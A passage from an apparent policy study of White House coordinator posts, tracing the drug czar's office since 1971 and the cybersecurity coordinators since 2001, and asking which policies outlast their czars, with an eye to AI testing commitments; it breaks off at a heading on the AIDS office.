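The same kind of study would be hard to run on czars. In their 2015 book, Vaughn and Villalobos used case histories to weigh the achievements and frustrations of particular czars. That is a sensible way to begin, since a larger sample would need an agreed list of czars, and journalists, senators and scholars have never produced one. Even with a longer list, a deeper problem would remain.

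Presidents tend to appoint a czar when a problem has become a crisis or when departments have already failed to cooperate. A simple comparison of policy areas with and without a czar can therefore give the wrong answer about how much czars help.

Consider a hypothetical set of 100 policy problems, half of them hard and half easy. Without a czar, policies last in 40 percent of the hard cases and 80 percent of the easy ones, and a czar adds 10 percentage points in either case. If presidents assign czars to 40 of the hard problems and 10 of the easy ones, policies last in 29 of the 50 cases with a czar (58 percent) and 36 of the 50 without (72 percent). Czars then appear to lower the rate by 14 points, even though they raise it for both hard and easy problems, because most of the problems they are assigned are hard.

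The error can also make czars look more effective than they are. When a president appoints a czar at the worst moment of an epidemic, things will often improve afterward whatever the czar does, because the worst moment is by definition followed by better ones. Crises also bring money and public attention, which might have kept a policy going without any coordinator. Czars who stayed for years are also much easier to find in the archives than those who left after four months, so informal lists probably contain too many successes.

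Following one office through several directors avoids some of this, because the subject stays the same while the person changes. But it doesn't explain why a president replaced a director at a particular time. It would be better to compare two problems of similar difficulty, only one of which got a czar, but people will disagree about which problems are similar.

Survival data also count offices that exist but don't function. In 2025 Trump's firings left the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, without enough members to decide cases for several months. A list of surviving agencies would still have included the board because its statute remained in force. An order can also remain in force without being carried out. Obama ordered the prison at Guantánamo Bay to close within a year, but it was still open when Trump reversed the order. When the official in charge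 of closing the prison moved to another job in 2013, the post was vacant for several months.

Hardly any of the data concern AI. Lewis's agency records stop in 1997 and Thrower's orders in 2013. Lowande and Poznansky's data run through the first half of 2021, so they include the first AI orders, from 2019 and 2020, but leave almost no time for a successor to revoke them. The testing and reporting commitments that governments have since obtained from AI companies are too recent to appear.

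## The drug czars, 1971 to 2026

Presidents have appointed drug coordinators, on and off, since 1971, so drug policy is the best area for studying turnover in a single job. Before 1989, Congress let the job expire once, Jimmy Carter abolished it, and Ronald Reagan vetoed a bill to bring it back. The Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) has lasted under six presidents since then, although Bill Clinton and Donald Trump both tried to shrink it.

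### Two offices and a veto

Richard Nixon created the Special Action Office for Drug Abuse Prevention by executive order on June 17, 1971, and put the psychiatrist Jerome Jaffe in charge. The Nixon Foundation's *No Final Victories* lists Jaffe as the first "drug czar". Jaffe had designed a program that treated soldiers addicted to heroin instead of punishing them. Nixon wanted to do the same at home and asked Congress for $155 million, according to the Nixon Foundation.

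Nixon described the order as a temporary measure until Congress passed a law, which it did in March 1972. The law gave the office a firmer legal basis but also abolished it and its top posts as of June 30, 1975. Much of the work continued. The same law provided for a National Institute on Drug Abuse, which opened in 1974 and took over the research, and many of the methadone clinics that Jaffe had promoted stayed open.

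In March 1976 Congress created a successor, the Office of Drug Abuse Policy. Gerald Ford signed the bill but did not want the office and never staffed it. Carter appointed Peter Bourne to run it in 1977, then moved within months to abolish it and pass its work to the White House domestic policy staff. He could do this without new legislation because Congress had temporarily allowed presidents to reorganize agencies unless either house objected. That permission lapsed in 1984, so a president could not close ONDCP the same way.

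In January 1983 Reagan vetoed a crime bill that would have created a Cabinet-level drug director, arguing that another layer of bureaucracy would cause friction between agencies. By 1988 crack cocaine had become an election issue, and in November Reagan signed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act, which created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP).

### The strategy and the budget certificate

The director's first duty is to write the National Drug Control Strategy, a public plan with measurable goals, a five-year projection of spending priorities and a description of each agency's part in it. ONDCP originally had to send Congress a strategy every year. A 2018 law tied the schedule to the presidential term instead (Sacco and Finklea, 2021, *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role*). A new administration must now publish its priorities by April 1 of its first year and a full strategy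 by the first Monday of the following February, then another every two years. Congress accepted that a new president would want a new drug policy, but required each one to publish it.

ONDCP oversees the drug budget its strategy depends on, which is $44 billion spread over 19 agencies, according to ONDCP's *2026 National Drug Control Strategy Released* (2026). It does not control most of that money, because Congress gives nearly all of it directly to the agencies. Budget certification lets the director influence the agencies' budget requests while they are still preparing them.

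*Drug Control* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, followed one full cycle, beginning with the strategy of February 1997. In April and June, ONDCP told departments which programs it wanted them to fund. Over the summer, agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sent their draft budgets to ONDCP and to their own departments at about the same time. ONDCP's analysts assessed whether each draft fitted the strategy, covered the requested programs and sought enough money. ONDCP considered this assessment a collective opinion, not a technical calculation. If a draft fell short, ONDCP wrote to the department listing what to fix.

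The departments submitted their own budgets in the fall. The director either certified each one in writing as adequate or refused. After a refusal, ONDCP had to name the program or sum that would make the budget adequate. By law the department had to comply before sending its request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget. ONDCP issued decisions on 14 drug budgets that year, covering about 93 percent of the proposed spending, and certified 13 of them.

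The exception was the Pentagon, which planned to spend $809 million on drug control. Barry McCaffrey, the drug czar and a retired general, asked for another $141 million: $75 million to reduce coca growing in the Andes, $30 million for the National Guard, $24 million for work with Mexico and $12 million for the Caribbean. On November 6, 1997, he refused to certify the budget. No drug czar had done that before, according to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997).

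Defense Secretary William Cohen replied the same day that the request was "excessive". He also objected that the Pentagon could not spend more in the Andes until Congress authorized it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight*, McCaffrey asserted that federal law let him direct the Pentagon's drug spending. He also gave his letter to the Washington Post. The White House spokesman, Mike McCurry, responded that the administration would settle the matter quietly and "not in The Washington Post".

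McCaffrey appealed to OMB, and in mid-December the Pentagon agreed to add money. The final request was $883 million, so McCaffrey got $74 million more, a little over half the increase he had asked for. The Pentagon also promised to shift $15 million in expected savings to the National Guard's drug work.

The certificate itself seems unlikely to have produced this result. The law required Cohen to comply, and he did not. The Pentagon moved only after ONDCP had taken its case to OMB and the president, an appeal McCaffrey could have made without the refusal. The refusal probably made the dispute harder to ignore and somewhat weakened McCaffrey's standing in the White House.

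Certification did less for the other three agencies that GAO examined closely. ONDCP certified the Justice Department's budget even though the DEA's fall budget was $82 million lower than its summer draft. After ONDCP drafted a letter refusing certification, the health department added about $192 million to its request for drug programs, mostly for treatment, but OMB then cut other money for prevention and treatment. The request for the department's substance abuse agency fell from $1.65 billion in June to a final $1.36 billion.

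The procedure has nonetheless become routine, and few coordinators' working practices have lasted as long. GAO (1993) had called the original plan, which required certification at program, agency and department level, impractical for an office with so few staff. GAO reported in *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) that agencies found the process useful for identifying priorities but still had complaints. Agencies still submit their drug budgets for review in the summer and certification in the fall, according to ONDCP's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* (2026). They also still report their spending to ONDCP each year, and ONDCP's *National Drug Control Budget 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2026) collects the latest reports.

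### The grants and their defenders

ONDCP also runs its own grant programs, which is unusual for a White House office. The largest, High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA), dates from the 1988 act. The director designates regions with serious trafficking, and a local executive board in each decides how federal, state and local police will jointly spend the grant. The Drug-Free Communities program, which Congress added in 1997, pays local coalitions of parents, schools, police and others up to $125,000 a year to prevent drug use among young people. It funded 733 coalitions in fiscal year 2020.

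Because of these grants, ONDCP has supporters all over the country. Nearly two-thirds of Americans live in a county that belongs to a HIDTA, according to the White House (2026). In fiscal 2026 the two main grant accounts made up about 94 percent of ONDCP's $463.6 million in funding.

In its budgets from fiscal 2019 on, the first Trump administration proposed moving HIDTA to the Justice Department, and Congress refused. ONDCP (2025) proposed the transfer again for fiscal 2026 and also proposed moving Drug-Free Communities to the health department. Roll Call's *Law enforcement groups oppose proposed anti-drug program cuts* (2025) reported that police chiefs and sheriffs objected. Sean Case, the police chief of Anchorage, argued that the existing arrangement gave state and local leaders an equal say. According to TribLive, others argued that ONDCP could be neutral among agencies because it enforced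 no laws itself. Congress kept the grants where they were and gave HIDTA $298.6 million, the same as the year before.

The administration tried again for fiscal 2027. On paper, ONDCP's budget would fall by 95 percent, to $21.8 million, but its operating budget and 72 staff would stay the same. The losses would fall on grant recipients. HIDTA would move to the Justice Department with $196 million, about a third less, according to the Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *What's at Stake for Federal Substance Use Disorder and Overdose Prevention Funding*. CADCA (2026), the lobby for the local coalitions, calculated that Drug-Free Communities would lose 36 percent.

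In July 2026, the White House announced $277 million for HIDTA and called it the largest investment in the program's history, but ONDCP's own figures show a larger appropriation, $302 million, for fiscal 2023. The announcement is still a good sign that the program is popular, since the same administration had just asked Congress to cut it. In November, ONDCP was still designating new areas, according to its White House news page.

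### Cuts, lapses and missing strategies

ONDCP's staff has been much easier to cut than its grants. In February 1993 Clinton, who had promised to shrink the White House staff by a quarter, reduced ONDCP from 146 positions to 25. Critics in Congress had complained that the office was a dumping ground for people owed political favors, and 52 of the 146 positions were political appointments, according to Education Week (1993). Clinton gave the director a Cabinet seat at the same time. John Walters, the acting director, resigned and called it "a joke" to have a Cabinet seat and no staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President to Cut Staff at White House* (1993).

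The cut hardly changed federal drug spending, which stayed at about $13 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). But it left very few people to review how others spent the money. Three years later Clinton asked Congress for $3.4 million to bring the staff back up to 150, because McCaffrey had agreed to take the job. NORML's *New Drug Czar Sworn In* (1996) quotes a White House official who explained to the Washington Post, "The general wants some troops to command." The office has since shrunk again, to about half its size in 1993.

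ONDCP has also spent long periods without a current authorization, the law that establishes a program and permits Congress to fund it. The original act authorized the office for only about five years, and Congress was late with every renewal.

| Authorization ended | Congress renewed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | September 1994 | 8 months |
| September 1997 | October 1998 | 13 months |
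| September 2003 | December 2006 | 3 years 3 months |
| September 2010 | October 2018 | 8 years 1 month |

The gaps in ONDCP's legal authorization add up to about 13 of its first 30 years. The office stayed open because Congress kept appropriating money for it, as the Congressional Research Service (2013) noted during the longest gap. This reversed the usual pattern, in which a law stays in force after its funding ends. An office with less support on the appropriations committees could have closed during any of these gaps without a vote to abolish it.

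The 2018 SUPPORT Act revived the old law and repealed the section that had made it expire, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, so ONDCP's existence no longer depends on renewal. The authorizations for its main grants ran out again in September 2023, but Congress has kept funding the grants. A second SUPPORT Act, which Trump signed in December 2025, extended many treatment and prevention programs through fiscal 2030, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Congress Reauthorized the SUPPORT Act, Now Comes the Hard Part* (2025). Duff, Heisler and Mickler (2026) point out, however, that the act itself provides no money.

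In May 2017, during the longest gap, a leaked draft budget proposed cutting ONDCP's $388 million in funding by 94 percent, according to Leafly's *Dasvidaniya, Drug Czar* (2017). The draft would also have cut 33 staff, nearly half the office. Acting director Rich Baum told colleagues that the cuts were "frankly heartbreaking", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Trump moving to slash budget for White House 'drug czar'*. Congress did not make the cuts, and by fiscal 2021 ONDCP had $436.6 million.

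Even so, the office stopped doing its most basic job. According to Sacco and Finklea, it issued no strategy in 2017 or 2018, although more than 70,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2017. Acting directors ran ONDCP in both years. The Senate confirmed James Carroll as director on January 2, 2019, and the next strategy appeared at the end of that month. The gap fits the finding that temporary leaders plan less far ahead, though an administration that had considered gutting the office may not have cared about its strategy.

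Trump's second administration has kept closer to the schedule. ONDCP published its priorities in 2025 and a full strategy on May 4, 2026, 13 weeks after the legal deadline. Sara Carter, a former journalist, was still the director on November 20 (Peña, 2026, *Sara Carter*). Nine confirmed directors served between 1989 and January 2025, about one every four years, which is slow turnover for a White House post.

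### Enforcement, treatment and results

Drug policy has changed direction more often than the office has changed leaders. ONDCP divides drug spending into supply reduction, which covers policing, interdiction and work abroad, and demand reduction, which covers treatment and prevention. Supply reduction received about 67 percent of the budget in fiscal 1999, 52 percent in 2017 and 43 percent in 2021. ONDCP has changed what it counts, so only the last two figures are closely comparable.

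Party explains less of this than one might expect. During Trump's first term, treatment spending rose from $12.2 billion in fiscal 2017 to $16.5 billion in 2020, while interdiction spending doubled. Congress can increase both sides of the budget when it is alarmed enough. Obama's drug office dropped the phrase "war on drugs" in 2009, and Trump's first administration did not return the budget to its 1990s proportions.

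Harm reduction, which aims to keep people alive while they are still using drugs, has been less secure. Under Joe Biden, federal grants could pay for strips that detect fentanyl in other drugs. In August 2026, *A Federal Policy Is Complicating How Organizations Battle the Opioid Crisis* (Maucione, 2026) reported new limits on using federal funds for test strips, which officials said enabled drug use. The change did not require abolishing an office or repealing a statute. Local groups that had built their overdose work around the strips expected to have more trouble distributing them.

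*White House Releases 2026 National Drug Control Strategy* (Martinez-Ruckman, 2026) describes a strategy with two aims, attacking the drug supply and reducing demand. Earlier administrations had similar aims but used different methods. The DEA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the strategy as building on "kinetic strikes against narcoterrorists", which a critic quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *White House Issues 2026 National Drug Control Strategy* (2026) said had killed more than 190 people. The strategy also promises easier access to treatment. Experts interviewed for KFF Health News' *Trump's Drug Strategy Aims To Bolster Addiction Services* welcomed that goal but thought the administration's cuts would make it harder to achieve.

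Congress has fixed one of the director's positions in law, which is to oppose any attempt to legalize a drug that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved for medical use. Directors of both parties have worked under this duty. It does not apply to state governments, and one state after another has legalized marijuana.

An office that lasts may still miss its goals. In 1993 GAO saw no sign of progress against hard-core drug use, although ONDCP had reported a drop in casual use. The Obama administration's 2010 strategy set seven goals for 2015, and GAO later told Congress that the government had fully met none of them. One goal was to reduce drug deaths by 15 percent, but deaths rose. ONDCP began an advertising campaign for teenagers in 1998. Several evaluations found no favorable effect on teenagers' behavior or beliefs, but Congress kept funding a version of the campaign until fiscal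 2011.

Overdose deaths have fallen since a peak in August 2023, and both parties want credit. The White House attributes the decline to Trump, but Mann (2026) reported in *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* that the biggest progress came under Biden. Neither claim shows that an ONDCP strategy caused the decline, because drug markets and treatment were changing at the same time.

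### ONDCP on the four measures

| Measure | Record since 1989 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The post exists | Six presidents have kept it, sometimes with an acting director | Survived |
| The rule is in force | Authorization lapsed for about 13 of the first 30 years; no expiry clause since 2018 | Survived with long gaps |
| Staff and money remain | Grants largely intact; staff cut from 146 to 25 in 1993, and 72 in 2026 | Money survived, staff only in part |
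| The practice continues | Budget reviews go on; no strategy in 2017 or 2018; harm reduction partly reversed | Mixed |

The last result depends on which practice one chooses. ONDCP would look like a model of continuity if judged only by budget certification, and a failure if judged only by fentanyl test strips. Certification has been easy for each president to keep because it can serve any drug policy. A commitment to a particular policy, such as paying for test strips, lasts only if each new administration agrees with it.

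A requirement to test AI models before release is also a commitment to a particular policy, but it has fewer defenders than HIDTA has among police departments.

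## The cybersecurity czars, 2001 to 2026

Since 2001, presidents have twice created the job of White House cybersecurity coordinator and let it lapse, and nobody held it for more than nine of those 25 years. The coordinators have never had grants to distribute, so when the first Trump administration closed the post in 2018, there were no grant recipients such as police chiefs or sheriffs to defend it. Congress created a statutory version in 2021. Several cybersecurity policies continued throughout, even in the years without a coordinator, so the coordinators probably weren't the reason those policies lasted.

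### Three versions of the job

In October 2001 George W. Bush made Richard Clarke, who had coordinated counterterrorism for Bill Clinton, his special adviser for cyberspace security. An executive order made Clarke chair of a board of officials from across the government. The board's main product was the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace, which relied mostly on companies to protect themselves voluntarily. Bush published it on February 14, 2003, and Clarke left that month. Two weeks after publishing the strategy, Bush abolished the board in an order that moved work to the new Department of Homeland Security. Clarke's deputy, Howard Schmidt, left that spring.

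Cybersecurity became the job of a low-ranking division in the new Department of Homeland Security. The division's first permanent director, Amit Yoran, quit in October 2004 after about a year, giving a day's notice. The department announced a more senior post in 2005 and took more than a year to fill it.

Barack Obama promised in May 2009 to appoint a White House coordinator but did not choose one until December, when he brought back Schmidt. Schmidt's successor, Michael Daniel, stayed until the end of the administration. Both worked on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, and no statute established their position. Donald Trump gave the job to Rob Joyce, who had run the National Security Agency's hacking unit.

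John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018. Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser to whom Joyce reported, resigned the next day, and Joyce soon decided to return to the National Security Agency. In May Bolton abolished the coordinator's post. The NSC said that two senior directors on its staff already handled cybersecurity and that removing a layer of management would speed up decisions and make it clearer who was accountable.

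Ronald Reagan had made a similar argument against a drug czar, and it has some merit, since a coordinator with no power to decide can easily become one more person to consult. But senior directors rank lower than the coordinator did, and agencies find them easier to ignore. In September 2018 the administration published its National Cyber Strategy, the first full one since Clarke's. Two years later the Government Accountability Office reported that, with the coordinator gone, it was unclear which official was responsible for making sure agencies carried out the strategy.

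| Holder | Post | Dates | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Clarke | Special adviser | October 2001 to February 2003 | Resigned |
| Howard Schmidt | Clarke's successor | February to spring 2003 | Resigned; Bush named no successor |
| Howard Schmidt | NSC coordinator | December 2009 to May 2012 | Retired |
| Michael Daniel | NSC coordinator | June 2012 to January 2017 | Administration ended |
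| Rob Joyce | NSC coordinator | March 2017 to May 2018 | Left; Bolton abolished the post |
| Chris Inglis | National cyber director | July 2021 to February 2023 | Resigned |
| Kemba Walden | Acting director | February to November 2023 | Left |
| Drenan Dudley | Acting director | November to December 2023 | Senate confirmed a director |
| Harry Coker | National cyber director | December 2023 to January 2025 | Administration ended |
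| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | August 2025 to November 2026 | Fired or resigned |
| Kirsten Davies | Acting director | A few days in November 2026 | Trump chose her as nominee |
| Jay Clayton | Acting director | Since November 2026 | In office |

### The commission's case and the law

Congress had already set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of legislators, officials and outside experts, to develop a national cyber strategy. In March 2020 the commission recommended creating a national cyber director, with a staff, in the Executive Office of the President. It wanted a post that a national security adviser could not abolish with a memo, and a Senate-confirmed director whom Congress could call to testify. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman on the commission, argued that only someone in the White House could develop a strategy for the whole government (Frazier,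 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*). He also wanted the director to have authority over policy and budgets across agencies.

Congress put the proposal to create the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) into the annual defense act. Trump vetoed the act in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, its only override of his first term, and the act established the office. As a separate bill, the proposal might well have died in committee.

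The law makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy. The director leads the coordination of agencies' work to carry out the strategy and of the government's plans for responding to major attacks, and reports to Congress every year. The director also reviews agencies' proposed cybersecurity budgets and advises agency heads on whether the budgets fit the strategy.

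That last power resembles the drug czar's budget certification but is weaker, because the cyber director can only offer an opinion. The law also leaves agency heads' powers unchanged, keeps the director out of criminal investigations and military and intelligence operations, and lets the president dismiss the director at will.

Congress created the office without funding it. Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, took over in July 2021, and the infrastructure act provided the office's first appropriation, $21 million, that November. By 2026, according to Frazier, Trump was proposing a budget that kept 85 full-time positions and cut $3 million.

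The actual number of staff seems to have been much lower. Raw Story's *Stephen Miller 'cleaning house' while Trump shames his latest casualty* (2026) relays a Politico report in which a senior administration official said the office had "no more than 25" staff, of whom at most ten were political appointees, mostly junior. The official was criticizing Cairncross at the time and may have chosen an unflattering figure. Even twice that number would leave the office more than 40 percent short of its budgeted staff.

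The statute has not produced longer-serving directors either. The three confirmed directors served about 16 months on average, compared with about three and a half years for Obama's two coordinators, whose post had no statutory basis. But the statute did change what happens when a leader departs. Clarke's and Joyce's posts ended when they left, whereas ONCD has gone without a confirmed director three times and remained open each time.

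### Power on loan from the president

John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who had both worked for the Solarium Commission, predicted much of this when Congress created the office. In an article that Frazier quotes, they wrote that the law gave the director duties but "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president." So a director who loses the president's confidence keeps the title and duties but can't do much. They also noted that Congress has usually been reluctant to tell presidents how to use their advisers, and a president who doesn't trust the cyber director can ask someone else.

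In January 2021, before the first national cyber director took office, Joe Biden made Anne Neuberger his deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. She stayed for the whole administration, so agencies and companies had two senior White House officials to deal with on cybersecurity, though Congress had created only the director's post.

Cairncross's record supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. By Frazier's account, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the administration to respond to the hacking abilities of new AI models in the spring of 2026, partly because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Trump then called off the signing of a draft order hours before it was due, reportedly at the urging of David Sacks, his former AI czar. Nobody had warned Cairncross or Bessent. Bessent runs a department with large legal powers, so the episode may reflect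 how Trump makes decisions more than any weakness peculiar to ONCD.

Cairncross had some influence. According to *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), he held technical meetings with the AI company Anthropic over the summer, after export controls had effectively taken its models offline. His office also contributed to the AI order that Trump signed in June.

Cairncross seems to have understood the problem. In his *Opening Statement For the Nomination of Sean Cairncross*, he told senators that the office's success depended "first and foremost" on human relationships. He also said that when he arrived at the Millennium Challenge Corporation, the foreign aid agency he ran in Trump's first term, it had bipartisan support and statutory authority but lacked strategic relevance. Costello and Montgomery had similar worries about ONCD.

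### How Cairncross left

Cairncross had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee. At his confirmation hearing he acknowledged that he had no technical background in cybersecurity but cited his experience at organizations that hackers had attacked. Inglis and other professionals endorsed him anyway, and the Senate confirmed him on August 2, 2025. In March 2026 the White House published the seven-page strategy his office had overseen (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

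On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. That Friday, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles as chief of staff from Monday, November 9, according to *Trump admin officials most likely to exit after devastating GOP defeat* (Parry, 2026). *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) lists the computer failures that followed: a Microsoft outage on November 12, a nationwide halt to air travel of more than four hours on November 13, trouble at JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines on November 16, and a disruption of the National Security Agency's network on November 17. Officials said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. News that Cairncross was leaving broke on Thursday, November 19.

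The first account of Cairncross's departure was favorable to him. Two sources told Isenstadt and Curi that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving now so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January.

Hanson reports that two White House officials gave the same outlet a different account, in which Miller had pushed Cairncross out for lacking strong cyber credentials. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *White House cyber director Sean Cairncross 'fired' by Donald Trump*, quoted a person close to the White House as saying Trump had "fully supported" a firing. Cairncross declined to comment. On Friday Trump told reporters, "I didn't think that person was good enough," according to Raw Story.

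Politico's sources gave a factional explanation. An industry source said Cairncross was well liked but "not in Miller's camp", and that Miller was clearing out people close to Wiles. A White House official said Miller had begun looking for a replacement at the start of his first week.

Trump's remark makes a purely voluntary exit hard to believe. The friendly account also fits poorly with Trump's decision to name Davies only as acting director at first and to nominate her several days later. The outages probably weren't the original cause, because if Miller's search did begin at the start of his first week, it began before the first outage. The week's headlines probably hurt Cairncross, though.

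That leaves credentials and faction as explanations, and both could be true. Davies has the experience that Cairncross lacked, including senior technology jobs at Siemens and Unilever, so the White House may have been sincere about qualifications. But Cairncross was no less qualified in November 2026 than when Trump chose him in February 2025. The chief of staff had changed, however, and Cairncross was out ten days after Miller started. Senate confirmation is supposed to give an official some standing, but it did not visibly delay his departure.

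The difference between a resignation and a firing may also matter legally. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act applies when an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and lawyers have disagreed about whether a firing counts. The same question arose in 2018, when the White House said that Veterans Affairs Secretary David Shulkin had resigned and Shulkin said he had not. Since the cyber director makes few binding decisions, a court may never need to settle the question for this office.

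### Two successors in a week

Davies was the Pentagon's chief information officer when Trump picked her on November 19. By November 23, he had decided to nominate her for the permanent post instead. A White House official said support from industry and across the government had persuaded him, according to Starks's *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (2026). A nominee generally cannot also be the acting official, so Davies became a senior adviser in the office and Clayton took over as acting director. Trump sent her nomination to the Senate on November 30, according to Webindia123's *Trump sends 10 nominations to Senate* (2026).

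Confirming Davies in the roughly five weeks before Democrats take over the Senate would be fast. Inglis waited about two months for confirmation in 2021, and Coker waited more than four in 2023. Davies has the advantage that the Senate confirmed her for the Pentagon job about a year ago. But another cybersecurity nomination has run into trouble. Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, refused to tell senators who won the 2020 election, Matishak reports. One senator from each party then promised to put a hold on his nomination, which would slow it.

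If the Senate does not vote in time, it would normally return Davies's nomination, and Trump would have to resubmit it to a Democratic Senate. Clayton could still run the office until about mid-June 2027 under the 210-day limit, and longer while a nomination is pending.

Clayton now holds three coordinating jobs: director of national intelligence, head of the Super Intelligence Force and acting cyber director. This may help in the short run, because one official can settle questions about AI and hacking that Bessent and Cairncross could not settle between them. But a single resignation or firing would leave all three jobs open. Starks notes that the intelligence post had an acting director from June to August, on loan from the agency that oversees housing finance.

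Experienced staff below the top level have been leaving as well. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October, according to Isenstadt and Curi. Also in June, ONCD hired CISA's head of infrastructure security, which set off a round of reassignments at CISA after a year of staff cuts there, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*.

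### The 2008 initiative and the NIST framework

Bush launched the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative with a classified directive in January 2008, when the White House had no cyber czar. Its twelve parts included cutting the number of connections between government networks and the internet, and installing sensors to spot intruders. Melissa Hathaway coordinated the work from the office of the director of national intelligence. Obama could have ended the initiative on his own authority, but he instead asked Hathaway to review the government's cyber policy. The review, published in May 2009, built on the initiative.

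Officials in permanent jobs did much to keep the initiative going after the change of party. Hathaway moved to the White House for the review but left that August, frustrated by the delay in naming a coordinator. Daniel, then a career budget official, had worked on the initiative since 2007, five years before he became coordinator. The Department of Homeland Security ran the sensors, a system called EINSTEIN, and had a budget and contractors for them. In December 2015 Congress required civilian agencies to use EINSTEIN, though it did not yet work well. A month later GAO reported that the system could recognize attacks on only a small share of the software flaws auditors had checked.

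The second policy to survive was the Cybersecurity Framework, which followed a failed bill. The bill would have set security standards for power companies, banks and other critical infrastructure, but it failed in the Senate in 2012. In February 2013 Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, to write voluntary standards within a year. NIST held workshops with companies and published the framework on time. It organizes security work under a few headings, such as identifying what needs protection and recovering from an attack, and lists existing technical standards for each.

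Companies could ignore the framework, which made it easy for a Republican president to keep. Congress wrote NIST's role into law in December 2014. In May 2017 Trump went further than Obama had and ordered every federal agency to use the framework. NIST issued a revised version in April 2018, the month Joyce announced he was leaving, and a second full version in February 2024. By then, the post of the coordinator who had helped create the framework no longer existed.

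### What Trump kept of Biden's last cyber order

Biden signed a long cybersecurity order on January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office. Trump did not revoke it on his first day, though an order signed that late is an obvious target. He left it unchanged until June 6, when he amended it with an order whose title began "Sustaining Select Efforts". It was unusual for Trump to announce that he was keeping parts of a Biden policy.

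He kept a plan to require security labels, beginning in January 2027, on internet-connected consumer devices that the government buys. CISA's hunt for intruders on agency networks and work on updating NIST's guidance for writing secure software also continued, and agencies still had a 2030 deadline to adopt a newer encryption protocol.

He cut the requirement that software vendors send the government machine-readable evidence of secure development, which CISA would have checked. The White House called the process unproven and burdensome. He also removed encouragement for agencies to accept digital identity documents from people applying for public benefits, arguing that illegal immigrants could abuse them. Agencies still had to list the kinds of product that offered encryption meant to resist quantum computers, but he dropped a rule obliging them to ask for it in contracts. He also cut a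 pilot project to defend energy facilities with AI.

ONCD had no confirmed director during this period. Coker had left in January, and Cairncross had his confirmation hearing the same week Trump signed the amendments.

### Czars or agencies

On this evidence, agencies did the most to keep cybersecurity policy going. The 2008 initiative began without a White House coordinator, NIST kept revising its framework after Bolton abolished the post, and much of Biden's order survived a six-month gap at the top of ONCD. In each case a permanent agency had staff assigned to the work and, usually, money from Congress.

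There is also a good argument that coordinators matter, because agencies can maintain a policy but rarely start one that cuts across departments. Somebody in the White House had to get the 2013 order through a dozen agencies and onto Obama's desk, and Daniel's office did that. A record of which policies survived would not show this kind of contribution, because it comes at the beginning.

The three policies are also a biased sample, since people remember them because they lasted. Obama's secret 2012 directive on when the government could launch cyberattacks did not last. Trump replaced it in August 2018, three months after the coordinator's post closed, with rules that gave the military more freedom. Biden's 2023 strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress never passed a law to do so. Clarke's strategy formally remained in place after his board was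 gone, but nobody was left in the White House to press agencies to carry it out.

Agreement between the parties also explains part of the record. Both want government networks to be secure, and coordinators from both have complained about conflicting cyber regulations. ONCD asked companies for examples of conflicts in 2023, and Cairncross told the Senate in 2025 that the office needed to streamline the rules. He might have taken that up even if Biden's staff had not worked on it.

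| Measure | Advisers and coordinators, 2001 to 2018 | ONCD, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The post exists | No: lapsed in 2003, abolished in 2018 | Yes, through one change of president and three vacancies |
| The rule is in force | Mostly: the 2013 order and NIST's framework lasted, the 2012 directive did not | Partly: the statute stands, and Trump cut parts of Biden's 2025 order |
| Staff and money remain | In the agencies, not the White House | Budget nearly steady; reportedly 25 staff or fewer for 85 positions |
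| The practice continues | Yes, for network monitoring and voluntary standards | Mixed: each administration wrote a strategy, but the second was seven pages long |

ONCD does better than its predecessors on the first measure, which is the one Congress aimed to improve. The agencies' record matters more on the other measures, which is worrying because CISA, for one, has been shrinking.

The policies that lasted also required little of private companies. Some covered the government's own networks, and NIST's framework was voluntary. The software evidence rule would have made vendors submit proof for officials to check, and it lasted less than five months. Of all these policies, it is the most similar to a duty to test AI models before release.

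## The AIDS and pandemic coordinators, 1993 to 2026

Congress established both ONCD and the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) by statute. ONCD has stayed open through three vacancies, but OPPR had no staff for about a year from mid-2025. OPPR is the latest in a series of health coordinator posts that began with AIDS in 1993. In most cases, a disease frightened the public, the president appointed a coordinator, and the post lapsed or emptied once the fear passed.

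The main exception is the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), the US program against HIV abroad, whose coordinator has had billions of dollars a year to distribute. Its statute and budget protected PEPFAR for two decades, but in 2025 the Trump administration dismantled much of it.

### The White House AIDS office

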